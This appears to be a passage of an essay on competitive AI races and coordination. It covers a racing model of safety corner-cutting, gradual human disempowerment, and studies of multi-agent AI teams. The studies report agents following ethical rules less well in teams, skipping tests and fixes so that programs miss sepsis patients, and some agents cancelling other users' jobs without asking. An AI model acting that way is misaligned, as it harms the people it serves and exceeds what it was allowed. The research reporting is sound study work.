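Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

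s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 2, full enmity and five teams, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for other cases give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
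| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. Information raises it because teams know when they need to cut corners. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and if capabilities are public, the leading team has to worry about the runner-up. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leading team can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to take more risks and overtake it.

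These patterns have exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

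The percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows µ or e for real companies. The model also assumes that the teams can't make agreements and that they all understand the risk. That last assumption makes the result more worrying, because five teams can face a 60% chance of disaster even though none of them prefers a disaster to any other outcome. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to take more precautions. Mergers and agreements change how the teams pursue their goals, while reducing enmity changes the goals themselves, since each team then gives more weight to another team's success.

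### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies slowly, without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or going on strike, and because these systems can't function without human work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.

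If AI systems could do most of that work better and more cheaply, companies that kept strict human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. Total wages could also fall while the economy grew. If an economy that produced 100 and paid 60 in wages grew to produce 1,000, but the workers' share fell to 5%, total wages would fall to 50. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the richest companies could use their money to influence it.

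Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. Redistribution might keep people comfortable, but they would have less and less say in where the economy was going. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't meet their basic needs. Getting each AI system to do what its designers intended wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, because a designer who refused to hand over decisions would lose to one who handed them over.

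The claim that societies look after people because they need their work is only partly right. Slave economies depended heavily on human labour and treated the labourers appallingly, so workers also seem to need the freedom to withhold their work. And if AI systems obeyed their owners, the owners would keep a great deal of power, which would be terrible for everyone else but wouldn't be the disempowerment of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises their scenario, points out that such accounts assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building chips and power stations.

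In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition. In some, such as the one between the ten firms or an arms race, everyone would prefer a different result. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these because all the parties have a reason to coordinate and better technology may help them do it. He is more worried about competitions in which good values are themselves a disadvantage.

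One reason to think they aren't is the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever works for others, just as a patient paperclip maximiser could copy a rival that only wanted power. Carlsmith thinks this assumption may well be false. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit anyone, and they may have fragile humans to protect. A "locust-like" agent that values only growth never has to use its resources for anything else. Suppose it started the same size as a kinder rival and grew by 10% a year, while the rival used a little of its resources for other things and grew by 9%. After a century, the locust-like agent would be about two and a half times as large.

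Nobody could make a deal with such an agent to stop growing, because growing is all it wants. In the same way, a firm that liked the harmful practice for its own sake wouldn't vote for the fine. Other agents would have to prevent locust-like agents from arising or restrain them by force, and Carlsmith finds the amount of control this might take frightening too. His argument depends on whether small advantages accumulate and whether a larger agent can take things from a smaller one, which he leaves open. But he identifies a case where coordination isn't enough, because the parties' final goals conflict.

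### When people do cooperate

People often solve problems like the ten firms', and intelligence can help. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which is much like the ten-firm problem with two players. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then rose to a high level in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the others.

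Repetition matters because players can punish cheating in later rounds. Suppose the ten firms agree to abstain every year, and that if any firm cheats, they will all adopt the practice from then on. A firm that cheats gains 4 this year and loses 5 in every later year. If each year has a three-in-four chance of being followed by another, the firm can expect three more years, so it can expect to lose 15 to gain 4. A firm gains by cheating only if the chance of another year is below 4/9. Proto and colleagues likewise found that when a game was more likely to end after each round, the higher-scoring groups no longer cooperated more than the others.

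So the higher scorers cooperated when it benefited them, which doesn't show that they cared more about their partners. In a later study that mixed people with high and low scores, the higher scorers played more harshly than they had among themselves. These experiments are good evidence that intelligence helps people see the value of a continuing relationship. They are less reassuring about a race to build the first superintelligence, since the losers may not get another round.

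Communities have also kept agreements going for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990), and found many that their users had managed well without central government control or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no one could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, a rule that was easy to check and hard to cheat. In successful communities, users tended to watch each other's use, start with mild penalties and help write the rules. Ostrom also described fisheries and other commons where cooperation had failed.

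Törbel's rules protected the common pasture for the villagers, and in 1483 they barred outsiders who bought land there from using the pasture. This probably made the arrangement easier to run, but it didn't give outsiders a reason why only the villagers should have the grass.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much the same on a global scale, and left out far fewer people. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that didn't join, which worked like the fine on the ten firms, and richer countries later set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and the ozone layer is recovering. This is strong evidence that people can fix one global threat without remaking civilisation. But few companies made these chemicals, substitutes were available or on the way,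 and hardly anyone had to give up anything they valued, whereas AI developers would have to give up much more.

### Groups of AI agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams were better at meeting business goals and worse at following ethical rules. Developers have trained most AI agents to behave well, and agents can exchange messages in seconds, but this may not be enough to make them cooperate well.

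*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reason. In one task, an agent had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so reaching 95% meant catching at least 27, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agent therefore had to choose between the two aims. The researchers gave the same task to a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

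With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So the gap did not consistently shrink or grow with capability.

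Much of the gap seems to have come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes that a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, finding and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage in the sepsis task, but much less of it in the news task.

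Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. The best remedy was for the manager to write down what safety required of the whole system and put one agent in charge of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The agents' failures also differ from the ten firms' because the agents' interests didn't conflict, and none of them gained anything by letting patients die. Each agent did its own part without looking after the goal they shared.

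*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that did have competing interests. Each user had a separate agent, and the agents had to share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator that served every user. When 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget, the coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team achieved 30%. Adding agents made them more passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

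Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per session, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Sessions with this interference usually had better overall results because an agent was setting priorities, though users whose jobs were cancelled might not think that made up for the loss.

In a further test, four agents had to get software changes through a shared queue before a deadline. The Opus 5 team achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The team achieved 97% when the researchers told the agents which changes mattered most to the release manager and had a team leader drop the least important one. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader, as long as they knew the order of importance. Paliskara and colleagues thus removed much of the problem by giving the agents a ranking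 of everyone's goals, but the release manager still had to make that ranking.

Agents can also fail because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services and could complete all eight possible jobs only if they sent at least six requests to one and two to the other. If they all reason the same way, they crowd into one service and leave the other idle. Giving each agent a different random number helped, but giving them all the same number did not. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a similar problem with traffic. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour per journey, but none of the AI agents did.

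These results don't contradict the experiments on human intelligence. The human players were deciding whether to resist a temptation, and the clever ones could see that giving in would leave them worse off later. The agents mainly struggled to notice what the group needed and to decide who should act, and more intelligence doesn't automatically fix those problems.

### Proposals to slow the race

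On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories could agree on this request while disagreeing completely about when to use the tools or where AI development should lead.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the racing model, these rules would set a minimum level of safety for every developer, so a company that takes precautions would no longer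 fall behind. They would do little about a competitor in a country without such a law.

Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan coordinates on means. It lets the government judge whether a particular step is too dangerous but takes for granted that more powerful AI is worth having. Rowson's complaint applies to it in full. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected instead that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He could be right about who would benefit even if the plan made AI safer, because in the racing model fewer teams usually means less danger. A waiting period doesn't settle whether a few companies should have that much power, which is a question about whom AI is for.

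OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went a little further on November 30. The Next Web reported that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This ranks one goal above another, which most pacing proposals avoid doing. It also answers the question of whether companies would ever choose to stop, though so far they have only stated their position.

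The limits require a measure of capability, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He expects it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score, a problem common to all proxy goals. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. Developers need such figures to check compliance with an agreement. Judging by the racing model, though, sharing them before there is an agreement could make the race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners.

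On the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked in September for a law. The compact doesn't yet have anything comparable to the Montreal Protocol's list of particular chemicals or its penalties for countries that stayed out.

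Oversight, disclosure and checks are means, so countries with very different aims could accept them. "Beneficial use" is the only part that directly concerns what AI should be for, and countries will find it easy to sign as long as nobody specifies who must benefit. Ten hospitals could promise beneficial use in good faith and still overuse their antibiotic, because each would be helping its own patients.
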